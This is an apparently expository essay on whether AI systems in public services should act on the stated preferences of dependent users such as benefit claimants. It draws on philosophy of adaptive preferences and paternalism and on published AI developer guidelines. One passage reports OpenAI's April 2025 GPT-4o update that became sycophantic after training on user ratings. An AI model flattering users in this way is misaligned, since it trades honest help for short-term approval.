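# Should AI systems follow the stated preferences of people who cannot leave a service?

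## Dependence, exit and what a stated preference can tell an AI system

Developers build AI systems to act on what people want, and the easiest way to find that out is to ask. A stated preference is what a person says they want or prefer, in words, in a rating or in a survey answer. It usually seems safe to take such statements at face value, because a person who dislikes a product can say so or buy another one. Some people have no such freedom. A benefit claimant has one benefits office, a prisoner has one prison doctor, and a village may have a single clinic. When can an AI system legitimately act on what these people say they want, given how little they had to choose from? Philosophers and economists argued over versions of this question well before anyone trained a model on user ratings.

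Dependence here means needing a service so much that losing it would cause serious harm. An exit option is an alternative that a person could switch to without unreasonable hardship. A person can depend on a service and still have an exit option, as when someone with diabetes needs insulin but has five pharmacies within reach. A small town's only cinema leaves its customers no exit option, but they don't depend on it because losing it would not seriously harm them. The hard cases are those where a person depends on the service and has no exit option.

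On 27 November 2026, for example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, took some of its online services offline after a cyber incident. The DWP (2026) promised that regular payments would continue and advised anyone who needed an unavailable service to try again later. It could advise little else, because no other department pays the same benefits. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* covers problems claimants might have faced in the meantime, such as missing payments, backdating new claims, reporting changes, and avoiding sanctions, which are benefit cuts for not doing what the rules require.

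The words "reasonably bear" matter because a person can have a legal right to switch services but no practical way to do it. Patients in Britain's National Health Service, for example, are allowed to change their general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who treats minor illness and refers people to specialists. But *Testing Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty Model* (James and John, 2021) cites official figures from 2015 showing that about a tenth of the population had fewer than two GP practices within three kilometres, and that some practices were full.

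### Leaving and complaining

The standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, a public service or a state can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, petitioning or organising, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment to the present provider that makes people slower to leave.

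Complaints lose force when nobody can leave a service. Complaining takes time and effort, so people mostly do it when they expect a result. A provider has a reason to deliver that result if unhappy users might otherwise take their money elsewhere. When users cannot leave, that reason disappears, and managers can ignore complaints without losing money. Some users realize this and stop complaining. Managers then see few complaints and may mistake resignation for contentment.

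But Hirschman also argued that people who cannot leave might use voice more, because it is all they have left, and that an easy exit can leave a service with fewer critics. His example was Nigeria's state railway, where other transport drew away customers who would otherwise have pressed the managers to improve. People are worst off when they have neither exit nor voice, which a short Tufts University guide to his book, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, calls a sign of oppression.

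James and John tested both versions. In July 2018 they had 1,528 UK adults read about a GP practice whose outstanding service had declined sharply. They told each person, at random, that the area had no other practice, one other, or four others. The number of alternatives had no detectable effect on people's willingness to complain or their belief that complaining would work. James and John do not think this refutes Hirschman, since they tested one imagined scenario in one health system. Dependence on a GP is also relatively mild. The government pays practices partly by the number of patients, so a practice loses money when patients leave, and a GP cannot stop a patient's income.

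In the same experiment, James and John told half of the participants that the practice had responded to patients' comments by admitting the decline and saying that it was working on the problem. They told the other half that it had not responded. The response raised satisfaction by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and among people with somewhere else to go it lowered the intention to leave by 1.1 points, although the care in the story had not improved. Reported satisfaction can evidently change a lot when the service does not, so an agency whose AI assistant sends prompt and courteous replies should probably expect better ratings for that reason alone.

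### How AI systems use what people say

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the preference-based approach, describes it as dominant in both the theory and the practice of the field. In the simplest case, a user types a request and the system carries it out. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions from other things a system could aim at, including what the user intends, what the user's behaviour reveals, and what is in the user's interest. The story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, is the usual warning against following instructions alone. Developers also train models on people's reactions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company starts from written principles and then uses thumbs-up and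 thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to teach its models to apply them. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added those ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The updated model was too eager to please, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

Surveys come earlier, when an agency is deciding what kind of system to run. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied how much accuracy 3,249 people in the US and the UK would give up for faster benefit decisions. An agency could use answers like these to calibrate its system. In the preprint of the study, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), respondents answered on a scale from "definitely a public servant" to "definitely the AI program".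 Many claimants will never get that choice outside a survey. Other things besides preferences also shape a model. Anthropic, for instance, uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long account of the values and behaviour it intends its model to have, in training.

### Ana's answer

Ana, an invented claimant, lives on a state benefit. Her benefits office has replaced its front desk with an AI assistant. She reports changes in her circumstances to it, and it decides, usually within minutes, what the office will pay her. No caseworker is available. When a feedback question appears at the end of a session, Ana answers that she is happy with fast automated decisions.

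Ana's office has gone further than the British one. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the DWP is testing an AI model that picks out claims for review in Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Still, Ana would have reason to want a human to check the work. Dong and colleagues note that AI in benefit systems has already led to unfair denials and false accusations of fraud.

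Ana's answer may mean that she used to want a caseworker but stopped because wanting one was pointless. This would be an adaptive preference, one that a person has because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel points out that people who have lived with deprivation may come to want less and to believe that this is all they can hope for, so an AI system responding to their preferences would be working from badly compromised data.

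The classic illustration of such a change is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, which the philosopher Jon Elster took as the model for his theory of adaptive preferences. A fox jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them, and walks off remarking that they are sour anyway. Someone who heard only this remark could not tell whether the fox had stopped wanting the grapes or was hiding his disappointment. In Aphra Behn's verse version of 1687, he is hiding it, grieving inwardly while he forces "a careless smile".

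Or perhaps Ana still wants a caseworker and is choosing the best available option. The feedback question was about fast automated decisions, and the only alternative she can imagine getting is slow ones. Her answer would then be sincere, but it would leave out what she wants most because nobody asked about it.

Ana may also be afraid. The system that collects her feedback also decides her payments, and she cannot know whether a critical answer would end up on her file. Misstating one's preferences out of fear or for advantage is called preference falsification. Ana's fear can have this effect even if it is mistaken. The office might remove every name before anyone reads the feedback, but she would still answer carefully if she doubted that.

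Finally, Ana may simply prefer a faster service. Her rent is due on Friday, the caseworkers she remembers were slow and sometimes rude, and she would rather deal with a machine. Sympathetic observers often overlook this possibility, which is unfair to her, because many people who could see a human clerk choose the machine.

In principle, some changes to Ana's situation would help tell these explanations apart. The table gives a rough guess at what she would do under each.

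| Why Ana says she is happy | If the office offered her a caseworker | If she were sure her answer was anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference adapted | She might well stay with the machine, at least at first | She gives the same answer |
| She is picking the best of what is there | She switches | She gives the same answer, but asks for a caseworker if the form leaves room |
| She is afraid to complain | She switches if she thinks it is safe | She gives a different answer |
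| She likes speed | She stays with the machine | She gives the same answer |

Letting Ana answer anonymously would reveal fear, and offering her a real caseworker would reveal an unspoken wish for one. But an adapted preference and a plain liking for speed could produce the same results in both tests, at least for a while. Telling them apart would require knowing how Ana came to feel as she does, or watching her for longer with a caseworker within reach. Because the offer has to be real, the office could learn the most only by providing the caseworker it lacks. The explanations can also overlap, since Ana might like speed, miss having a person to talk to, and be a little nervous about saying so.

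### Choosing from the menu and approving of it

How much this matters depends on how the office uses Ana's answer. A person's menu is the set of options actually open to them when they choose or answer. Ana's menu has two options, fast automated decisions and slow ones. The office can use her answer for choice within the menu, which means deciding which option to give her. Or it can treat her answer as approval of the menu, which means taking it as evidence that the options themselves are acceptable.

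Ana's answer is fairly good evidence of which of the available options she prefers. Whether she has adapted to her situation, is making the best of it or just likes speed, she would rather have the fast decision than the slow one, and the office helps her by providing it. The exception is if she is afraid, because she might then want a slower decision with more checking but not dare to ask for it.

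The same answer is much weaker evidence that she approves of the menu. If she wants a caseworker but didn't say so, or was too frightened to, the office would be wrong to read her answer as approval. If her preference adapted to the short menu, the office would be using an effect of that menu to justify keeping it short, though philosophers disagree about how far adaptation discredits a preference. Her answer supports an office without caseworkers only if she likes speed for its own sake, and even then only in her own case. It is weak evidence about a claimant whose payments the machine has wrongly stopped.

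People can easily move from the first use to the second without intending to. A manager might add up a few thousand answers like Ana's and report high satisfaction with automated decisions, and a year later someone might use that figure to argue against hiring caseworkers. Ratings used in training have a similar limitation. They cover only what the assistant did, and it cannot provide a conversation with a caseworker, so no number of positive ratings could show that people would prefer one.

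Usage figures are even worse evidence of what people want. When OpenAI tries out a new model on a small share of its users, it looks at usage patterns alongside their ratings. That makes some sense for ChatGPT, whose users can mostly go to a competitor. But Ana logs in every week because her rent depends on it, and in the usage data she would look like a devoted customer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the general worry that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they come to want. If months with the assistant had taught Ana to stop expecting a human being, her satisfaction score would record that as a success.

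People who agree on all of this can still take three main positions on what the office and its AI system should do. Deference means acting on what Ana says without correcting it, on the grounds that she knows her own life better than the office does. Paternalism means overriding or steering her choice for her own good, on the grounds that her words may understate what she needs. A structural remedy means changing the options, rules or power around her, for example by restoring the option of a caseworker and then asking her again.

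## The case for acting on what dependent users say

Defenders of deference can accept that Ana is sometimes wrong. They think an office that overrules her will usually make things worse, and that the decision would be hers even if the office could do better. Both arguments go back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), still the standard defence of letting adults run their own lives.

### Who knows best, and who decides

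Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Officials who step in rely on general assumptions about what people need, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for a particular person. Ana knows that her rent is due on Friday and that her landlord has already let her pay late once, but neither fact is in her file.

This argument is about likelihood, so the office could in principle be the better judge. A system that had handled a million claims might predict better than Ana which claimants will fall into debt. The office certainly knows things about its assistant that she doesn't, such as how often it stops a payment by mistake and how long an appeal takes. Mill argued that a passer-by may grab a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the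 river. But if the man knows the bridge is risky, the decision to cross is his. By the same reasoning, the office should tell Ana the error rate, and then give her the fast decision if she still wants it.

Mill's argument from a person's authority over their own life holds even if the office is the better judge. He wrote that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode". He thought people's mistakes did less harm than letting others force their idea of what is good on them. But he would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give it up. A follower of Mill could let Ana choose the machine every month and still refuse to let her sign away all future right to a human decision.

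Most philosophers accept something like the bridge exception. In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a survey of the debate, Begon calls the resulting position soft paternalism, a term from Joel Feinberg. Soft paternalists leave people's voluntary choices alone, however harmful, but protect them from harmful choices that they make in ignorance, say, or under coercion. This could go badly for dependent people. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whom Begon cites, counts a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. That might cover nearly everything Ana does at the benefits office, and a soft paternalist who adopted the definition could overrule her whenever her choice looked harmful. A defender of deference can grant that her choice is not fully voluntary but object that overruling her wouldn't help, because her problem is that she has only two options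 and the office would leave her with one.

### Care without respect

People often resent paternalism even when it works. Seana Shiffrin's explanation (2000) is that paternalists substitute their judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they assume theirs is better. This need not involve force. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a man won't help a friend put up shelves because he thinks learning carpentry would be good for her and doubts she would learn it otherwise. He is free to refuse, but his reason is paternalistic. Begon adds a case from Daniel Groll in which a doctor operates on an unconscious patient before she wakes because he fears she will refuse surgery. Even if she would have agreed, he has treated her paternalistically, because she never got to decide.

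Groll's case matters here because AI systems can be good at predicting what people would choose. An assistant might correctly predict that Ana would choose the fast decision and give it to her without asking. She would probably not mind if the office skipped the question to save her time, but if it did so because it did not trust her to answer well, she would have the same complaint as the patient.

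Stephen Darwall argues in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006) that, within certain areas of life, people have the authority to demand that others let them choose. On this view, someone who acts for another person's good against her will fails to respect her, even if he cares about her a great deal and is right about what is good for her.

This view is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to bring back caseworkers. Shiffrin holds that giving people options they have asked not to have can itself be paternalistic. If Ana had said that she never wanted to deal with a caseworker again, and the office hired one because it thought human contact would do her good, she could reasonably object. But she has not said this, and the office might hire a caseworker because other claimants want one, which would not imply any distrust of her.

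It is also unclear whose attitude matters when software overrules someone. The assistant may have no opinion of Ana's judgement. Presumably the disrespect, if there is any, comes from the people who decided it should look beyond what claimants tell it.

### Sensible choices from a poor menu

Critics of deference say that some preferences don't deserve this respect because hardship produced them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of her examples is a woman who put up with an abusive husband.

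In 2007 the philosopher H. E. Baber replied that the women in such examples would choose better lives if they knew about them and had the option, and that they are badly off because they can't get them. A woman with no income who stays with a violent husband has shown that she prefers staying to being destitute, but not that she prefers it to having a safe home and a wage.

Similarly, Ana would pick fast over slow whether she liked caseworkers best or least, so nobody can tell from her choice alone that her preferences are deformed.

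Baber also argued that people who have come to like conditions that others consider bad are usually still better off getting what they like. If Ana has come to enjoy dealing with the machine, switching it off for her own good would take away something she values. Nussbaum worries that such a theory gives nobody a reason to improve things, since people already have what they prefer. Baber thinks the reason remains, because in most of these cases people would prefer something else if they could get it. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defends this view against another critic, Serene Khader, arguing that the criticism rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is. Preferring something means comparing it with something else, whereas a person can desire a thing on its own.

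Part of Baber's argument is a prediction that people will take something better when they can. That seems safe for a woman facing violence or hunger, but less safe for people at a benefits office, some of whom would choose the machine over a caseworker. Anyone who used Baber's argument to insist that Ana must secretly want a caseworker would no longer be deferring to her.

Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) examines such choices among women of the Pirzada, a Sufi community in Delhi, who lived in purdah, the practice of veiling and secluding women. They complained that it restricted their movement and education, but they also valued the respectability it gave them and knew what they would lose by abandoning it. Narayan sees these women as bargaining. They take a bundle of things, some of which they want and some of which they don't, because they lack the power to choose only the parts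 they want. She thinks Western observers tend to see them instead as either prisoners who have no choice at all or dupes who accept everything.

Ana's bundle gives her a quick decision but nobody to talk to. She can accept it knowingly and still dislike half of it. Narayan would count her choice as autonomous as long as she is a competent adult and nobody is outright coercing her. This standard is low and leaves out much that might be wrong with Ana's situation, but a higher one would give officials more power over the people who already have the fewest options.

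### Who loses when an office discounts answers

Suppose the office gives less weight to claimants who have no alternative, because their answers are less reliable. Of 100 claimants, 80 can only use the assistant, while 20 can afford an adviser who deals with the office for them. If the office counts each of the 80 answers as a quarter of an answer, they add up to 20, so a fifth of the claimants now have half the say. The other 80 already couldn't leave the service, and now their complaints count for less too. The office will rely more on other people's idea of what they need, which is probably a poor one, since Dong and colleagues found that people who don't claim benefits are bad at judging what claimants want.

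Britain similarly denied the vote, until 1918, to people receiving parish relief, the poor relief of the time. Mill defended this exclusion in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), arguing that people who depended on others for their subsistence gave up their claim to equal rights. He also denied the liberty he defended in *On Liberty* to whole peoples he regarded as backward, having worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His reasons had nothing to do with adaptive preferences, but he too denied dependent people a say. A modern defender of deference has to drop these exclusions.

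Begon sees a similar danger in deciding who is competent to choose. The people who set the threshold may build in their mistrust of certain groups, or of anyone inclined to make certain choices. Begon has also argued against assuming that the preferences of marginalised people are "merely adaptive" and therefore safe to ignore. An office could easily make that assumption only about claimants who complain, while taking satisfied claimants at their word.

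### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat users' wishes, and both lean towards deference. The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values include human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

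In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Ana. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally or chases immediate approval, but it also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Groll's surgeon made roughly this mistake. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

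Ana's case is difficult partly because she is not the only one giving the assistant instructions. If her office built it on an OpenAI model, the office would be what OpenAI calls the developer, and its instructions would outrank hers. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) explained that the company gives developers so much latitude because it trusted that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That is a reasonable assumption for a shopping assistant, but a benefits office has no competitors, so it can restrict Ana as much as it likes without losing her. Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a core reason for having the rules, which is the hope that more people can "access, understand, and help shape" AI. Ana has access,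 but she may not be able to understand the assistant or help shape it.

Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on its model Claude, and the users of those products. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing and to avoid encouraging reliance that is not in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, however, Claude should show that it cares about their having other support too.

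This test works best for people who could rely on something else. Ana might well endorse relying on the assistant even after long reflection, because she would not get paid otherwise. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Ana would find that useful to know, but she has no other office to try.

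### What the office may do with Ana's answer

An office that defers to Ana tells her how often the machine gets things wrong, makes it safe for her to answer honestly, and gives her fast decisions if she asks for them. It also notes anything she asks for that was not on the form.

The arguments for deference don't justify citing Ana's satisfaction as a reason to do without caseworkers. She is an expert on her own circumstances, but she doesn't know how the machine treats thousands of other claimants. Her authority over her own life doesn't extend to the office's staffing, which affects everyone who claims. If Baber and Narayan are right, she may also be accepting a bundle whose parts she would rather choose separately.

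Mill himself refused to read a lack of complaint as approval. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he considered the claim that women do not object to the rule of men and therefore accept it. He replied that many did object, and that far more would complain of ill-treatment by their husbands if complaining did not so often bring more of it. He added that people under a long-established power complain first about its abuses, not about the power itself. So if the office hears only about late payments, it should not conclude that claimants are content to have no caseworkers.

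Critics say that following stated preferences rewards whoever set the options, even if the office never cites a satisfaction score. Suppose 60 per cent of claimants choose the fast automated decision when the slow one takes two weeks. The office lets the slow queue grow to eight weeks, and the share rises to 95 per cent. The automated service has not improved, but by making the alternative worse, the office can now send nearly everyone through its cheapest channel while giving them what they ask for.

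The defender replies that refusing Ana would punish the wrong party. If the office withheld the fast decision because the options it gave her were unfair, she would miss her rent and the office would lose nothing. Anyone who objects to the eight-week queue should raise it with the office without holding up her payment.

That argument is convincing as long as somebody can hold the office to account. If nobody can, every claimant who takes the fast decision makes it a little easier for the office to let the slow queue grow, which harms people who need a more careful decision. A strict defender of deference would still give Ana what she asked for, but would have to admit that this may leave other claimants worse off.

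## The case for looking past what dependent users say

Deferring to stated preferences works poorly when people do not realise how badly off they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of people who are very ill but believe and say that their health is fine. A clinic that went by their answers would leave them untreated. An anonymous survey wouldn't help, because they are already saying what they believe. Because people can adapt to bad circumstances in this way, Amartya Sen concluded that their feelings about their lives cannot be the only measure of how they are doing.

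### Contentment at the brick kiln

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), makes a similar argument through the lives of several Indian women. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children on hers and also did all the housework. She firmly defended her bodily integrity, but she did not protest about her pay or her husband's spending. She knew this was how things were and did not waste energy getting upset. Nussbaum thinks she did not see this treatment as wrong.

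Jayamma would presumably have taken equal pay if the kiln had offered it, so Baber could still say that Jayamma preferred it all along. But she made no complaints from which anyone could have learned this.

Nussbaum talked with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were much more discontented, yet they would not have gone back. A survey that asked only how satisfied they were might well have made the programme look like a failure.

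Nussbaum rejects counting every existing preference equally, because a government that did so would leave Jayamma's wages as they were, since she accepted them. She also rejects ignoring preferences altogether, because that would discard what people have learned from experience. Her standard is a list of ten central capabilities, which are things that everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be. They include bodily health, bodily integrity, political participation, and practical reason, which means being able to form and examine a plan for one's own life. If habit has led someone not to want an item on the list, that preference does not count when a society chooses its basic principles. She does not object to all adaptation. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird, for example, avoids a lifetime of frustration and gives up nothing he was entitled to.

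Because the list covers opportunities, a government must make sure that people can get enough food but must let a religious person fast. In Ana's case, the office would have to look beyond her satisfaction and check whether she can afford food and rent and can get a wrong decision corrected. If she needs a caseworker for that, the office should provide one, and she could still use the machine for everything else. Nussbaum's argument is therefore mostly about which options the office should offer, and it gives the office very little reason to take the quick decision away from Ana.

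### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader also thinks that some preferences are a poor guide to policy, but objects to feminist writing that portrays poor women as mere victims of their cultures. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the definition in Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which has three conditions:

1. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
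2. The person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
3. Other people believe that the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader's definition of an adaptive preference is narrower than the usual one because it excludes harmless preferences, even those people have only because they lack other options. Khader also avoids saying that bad conditions caused the preference, since that would make people sound like passive products of their conditions.

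Ana's preference for fast decisions fails the first condition. Getting the rent money on time hardly conflicts with a minimally good life, so the office has no reason to correct her, even if she would have wanted something else in a better-run office. But suppose she has also come to accept that nobody can challenge the machine's decisions, even when they leave her without money for food. That acceptance does conflict with a minimally good life. It also meets the other two conditions if she formed it after years of dealing with an office that ignored appeals and would probably change her mind in one that answered them.

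Khader's response would be to talk to her. Officials should start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with the people affected what it means in their lives and what stands in its way. Officials can still mistake the best of a bad set of options for what a person really wants. They may also overlook a trade-off that someone else has forced on her. Khader gives the example of a woman who risks HIV rather than anger her husband, because she would otherwise lose her income and physical security. Or they may take an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, for example by assuming that Ana must be lonely because she likes dealing with a machine. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* makes a related proposal for health care, which is to understand how a preference came to make sense to the patient instead of judging it in isolation.

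The reviewer found these warnings illuminating but disagreed with the definition. Khader allows that some adaptive preferences are rational, and in those cases she would change only the conditions. The reviewer asks why anyone should call such preferences adaptive, when they look like ordinary choices made in bad conditions. Khader also admits that people who really do not want to flourish are a difficult case for her theory.

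A more practical problem is that the office controls Ana's income, so she has a reason to agree with whatever its official seems to want her to conclude. Someone with no power over her payments would therefore probably have to hold the conversation.

### Respect for people who disagree

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) argues that people can be disrespected even if nobody forces them to do anything. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect means treating them as authorities on their own good, whose ideas about it deserve to be taken seriously.

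Nussbaum's list allows for the first kind, because people can turn down the opportunities it guarantees. But a state that adopts a list of what makes a life fully human also tells those who disagree that they have misunderstood their own lives. One citizen may think this about another, but Terlazzo argues that when the state says it, the state divides citizens into those it trusts to know their own good and those it does not.

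Nussbaum later described the list as something that people with very different beliefs could accept for political purposes, which seems to answer the objection. Terlazzo thinks that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences does not fit this description. For Nussbaum, a real opportunity requires more than outside resources. A woman who cannot read lacks the opportunity to read even if she has books, and long inequality can create emotional barriers that also take away opportunities. Terlazzo infers that a person may lack a real opportunity for something she does not value, in which case her refusal would count only after she came to see its value.

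Two women may both believe, after much thought, that it is wrong for women to go to school, though one went to school and the other never could. On one reading of Nussbaum that Terlazzo considers, the first woman's belief is her own, but the second woman's remains adaptive until she gives it up. The state would then distrust only the second woman's judgment about her own good, even though she is the one who has already suffered the injustice.

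Terlazzo suggests defining adaptive preferences instead as those that people themselves would be very unlikely to want if they thought carefully about them in better circumstances. Officials could still use a list like Nussbaum's to look for things that keep people from thinking freely, but they would not conclude that someone who still disagreed with the list was mistaken. Ana's office could therefore offer everyone a caseworker without judging claimants who don't want one. If Ana tried the new caseworkers, thought about it, and went back to the machine, the office would have no further reason to question her preference.

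Terlazzo intends the objection to apply to Khader, who also judges preferences by a standard of flourishing. But a definition without such a standard would not help officials tell which preferences matter, because many harmless ones, such as a taste for the cheapest brand of coffee, would also change if people's circumstances improved.

The two accounts can be combined, so that a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person has had no real alternative to it. If a real alternative must be one that officials consider valuable, they can act in more cases, but they are again judging other people's ideas of the good. If it only has to be one that the person thought worth serious consideration, officials must leave more people alone, including a severely depressed man who seriously considered treatment and declined it. The second version is more respectful but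 will sometimes let a person come to harm. Under either version, the office should leave Ana's preference for speed alone and worry about her acceptance of decisions that nobody can challenge.

### Offers with a threat attached

None of this would force Ana to do anything. Many welfare states do pressure claimants, by requiring them to join training or other programmes meant to help them find work. *In Their Own Best Interest* (Molander and Torsvik, 2022) examines whether the claimants' own good could justify this. Such a requirement is a throffer, the philosopher Hillel Steiner's word for an offer joined to a threat. A claimant who turns down an ordinary offer of training is no worse off than before, but one who turns down a throffer loses some or all of their benefit.

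A throffer need not be paternalistic, since governments also defend these requirements as ways to save money, maintain public support for benefits, or be fair to the people who pay for them. Molander and Torsvik set those reasons aside and classify the paternalistic arguments in two ways.

Unlike soft paternalists, hard paternalists would override a harmful choice even if the person was well informed and had thought it through. Paternalism can also concern ends or means. Paternalists about ends think they can know what is good for people regardless of what those people value, a view philosophers call perfectionism. Paternalists about means accept people's goals and try to correct how they pursue them.

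Suppose Ana's office brings back caseworkers, requires her to see one every month, and cuts her benefit if she stays away. The office could defend the rule in four ways.

| | Paternalism about ends | Paternalism about means |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Becoming more self-reliant is good for Ana, whether or not she cares about it | The meetings would help her get what she wants, such as correct payments, so she must go even if she has thought it over and would rather not |
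| Soft | The meetings are good for her whatever she thinks, but the office may insist only because she is not thinking clearly | The meetings would help her get what she wants, and she stays away only because she misunderstands them or can't bring herself to go |

Molander and Torsvik find both versions of paternalism about ends unconvincing. To the claim that work is good because it makes people self-reliant, they reply that many wealthy people seem to live well without working. They regard the daily structure and company that a job provides as by-products of earning a living, which do not make work good in itself. If work is valued as self-realisation, most of the jobs that claimants can actually get fall short. They also think that a state should not impose one idea of the good life on citizens who reasonably disagree about it. Soft paternalism about ends is also hardly consistent. If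 Ana's own view does not affect what is good for her, there is little point in asking what she would accept if she were thinking clearly.

Paternalism about means looks more promising. Lawrence Mead, its best-known defender in welfare policy, argues that claimants commonly say they want to work but don't act on it, and that requirements get them to do so. A soft paternalist would have to show that each claimant failed to act because of ignorance or weak will. Officials would have to examine every claimant's ability to choose, which would be intrusive and probably demeaning, and different officials would reach different results. The alternative is to presume that claimants in general are bad at choosing.

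Molander and Torsvik therefore think the best candidate is hard paternalism about means, because it requires no judgement about anyone's competence. It still depends on three claims. The first is that the programmes improve claimants' chances of work on average, and the research on this is unclear. The second is that getting a job is worth the hassle and lost time of the programme by the claimants' own standards, which officials cannot easily know. The third is that some people who would benefit are likely to stay away if the programme is voluntary. Low attendance would not prove this, because some of those who stay away have no realistic prospect of work.

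Even if all three claims were true, the threat would also fall on people who cannot work, which is unfair, and on people who would have attended anyway, which is wasteful. It is also not obvious that turning down a course harms a person enough to justify taking the decision away from them. Molander and Torsvik conclude that even the best paternalistic case for compulsory programmes fails, though they leave open whether one of the other arguments might succeed.

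The same reasoning applies to Ana's monthly meetings. Suppose 60 of every 100 claimants would attend voluntarily, and another 25 would gain nothing from attending because their payments are already correct. The threat could help at most the remaining 15, and only those who care more about the corrected payment than the lost afternoon. But all 100 would live with the threat, and it would most frighten those with no family or friends to help them if the office cut their money.

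### Serving informed preferences or interests

In 2020 Gabriel gave an early statement of what adaptive preferences mean for AI. One prominent proposal at the time was for AI systems to infer people's goals from their behavior and help achieve them. Gabriel calls this alignment with revealed preferences and gives three reasons against it. People want some things that harm them, for example because of addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, people adapt to deprivation by hoping for less, so a system that followed their preferences could continue the discrimination that had lowered their hopes.

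Gabriel then considers whether a system could instead act on informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. This would remove many mistakes, but designers would have to correct the preferences they observed, and a perfectly informed person can still want something self-destructive. It also might not have helped Jayamma. She presumably knew that the kiln paid women less, but she lacked the idea that this wronged her, and a list of facts might not have given her that idea.

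A system could instead serve people's interests, such as health, shelter, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth. This is close to Nussbaum's standard, and a system that followed it would not treat Jayamma's silence as a reason to leave her pay unchanged. Gabriel thinks this standard is incomplete, because knowing what is good for each person does not settle what they are entitled to or how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He favours principles that combine people's instructions, preferences and interests and that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. For Gabriel, then, adaptation is a reason not to rely on preferences alone, but it does not give systems a general licence to override them.

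More recent work has taken up parts of this argument. Gabriel was concerned about people who had learned from hardship to expect little, and *Constructive Alignment* extends that concern to the AI system's own influence on users. Anthropic's test of what a user would endorse on reflection is a form of informed preferences. OpenAI's warning about guessing what someone "really" wants applies to the correction that Gabriel said designers would have to make.

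### Who decides what Ana would want

Anyone who wants to act on Ana's informed preferences has to judge what she would choose if she knew more or had better options. In practice, the office or the company that built its assistant would probably make that judgment. Both have something to gain from the answer. For example, an office short of money has a reason to conclude that a fully informed Ana would choose its cheapest service.

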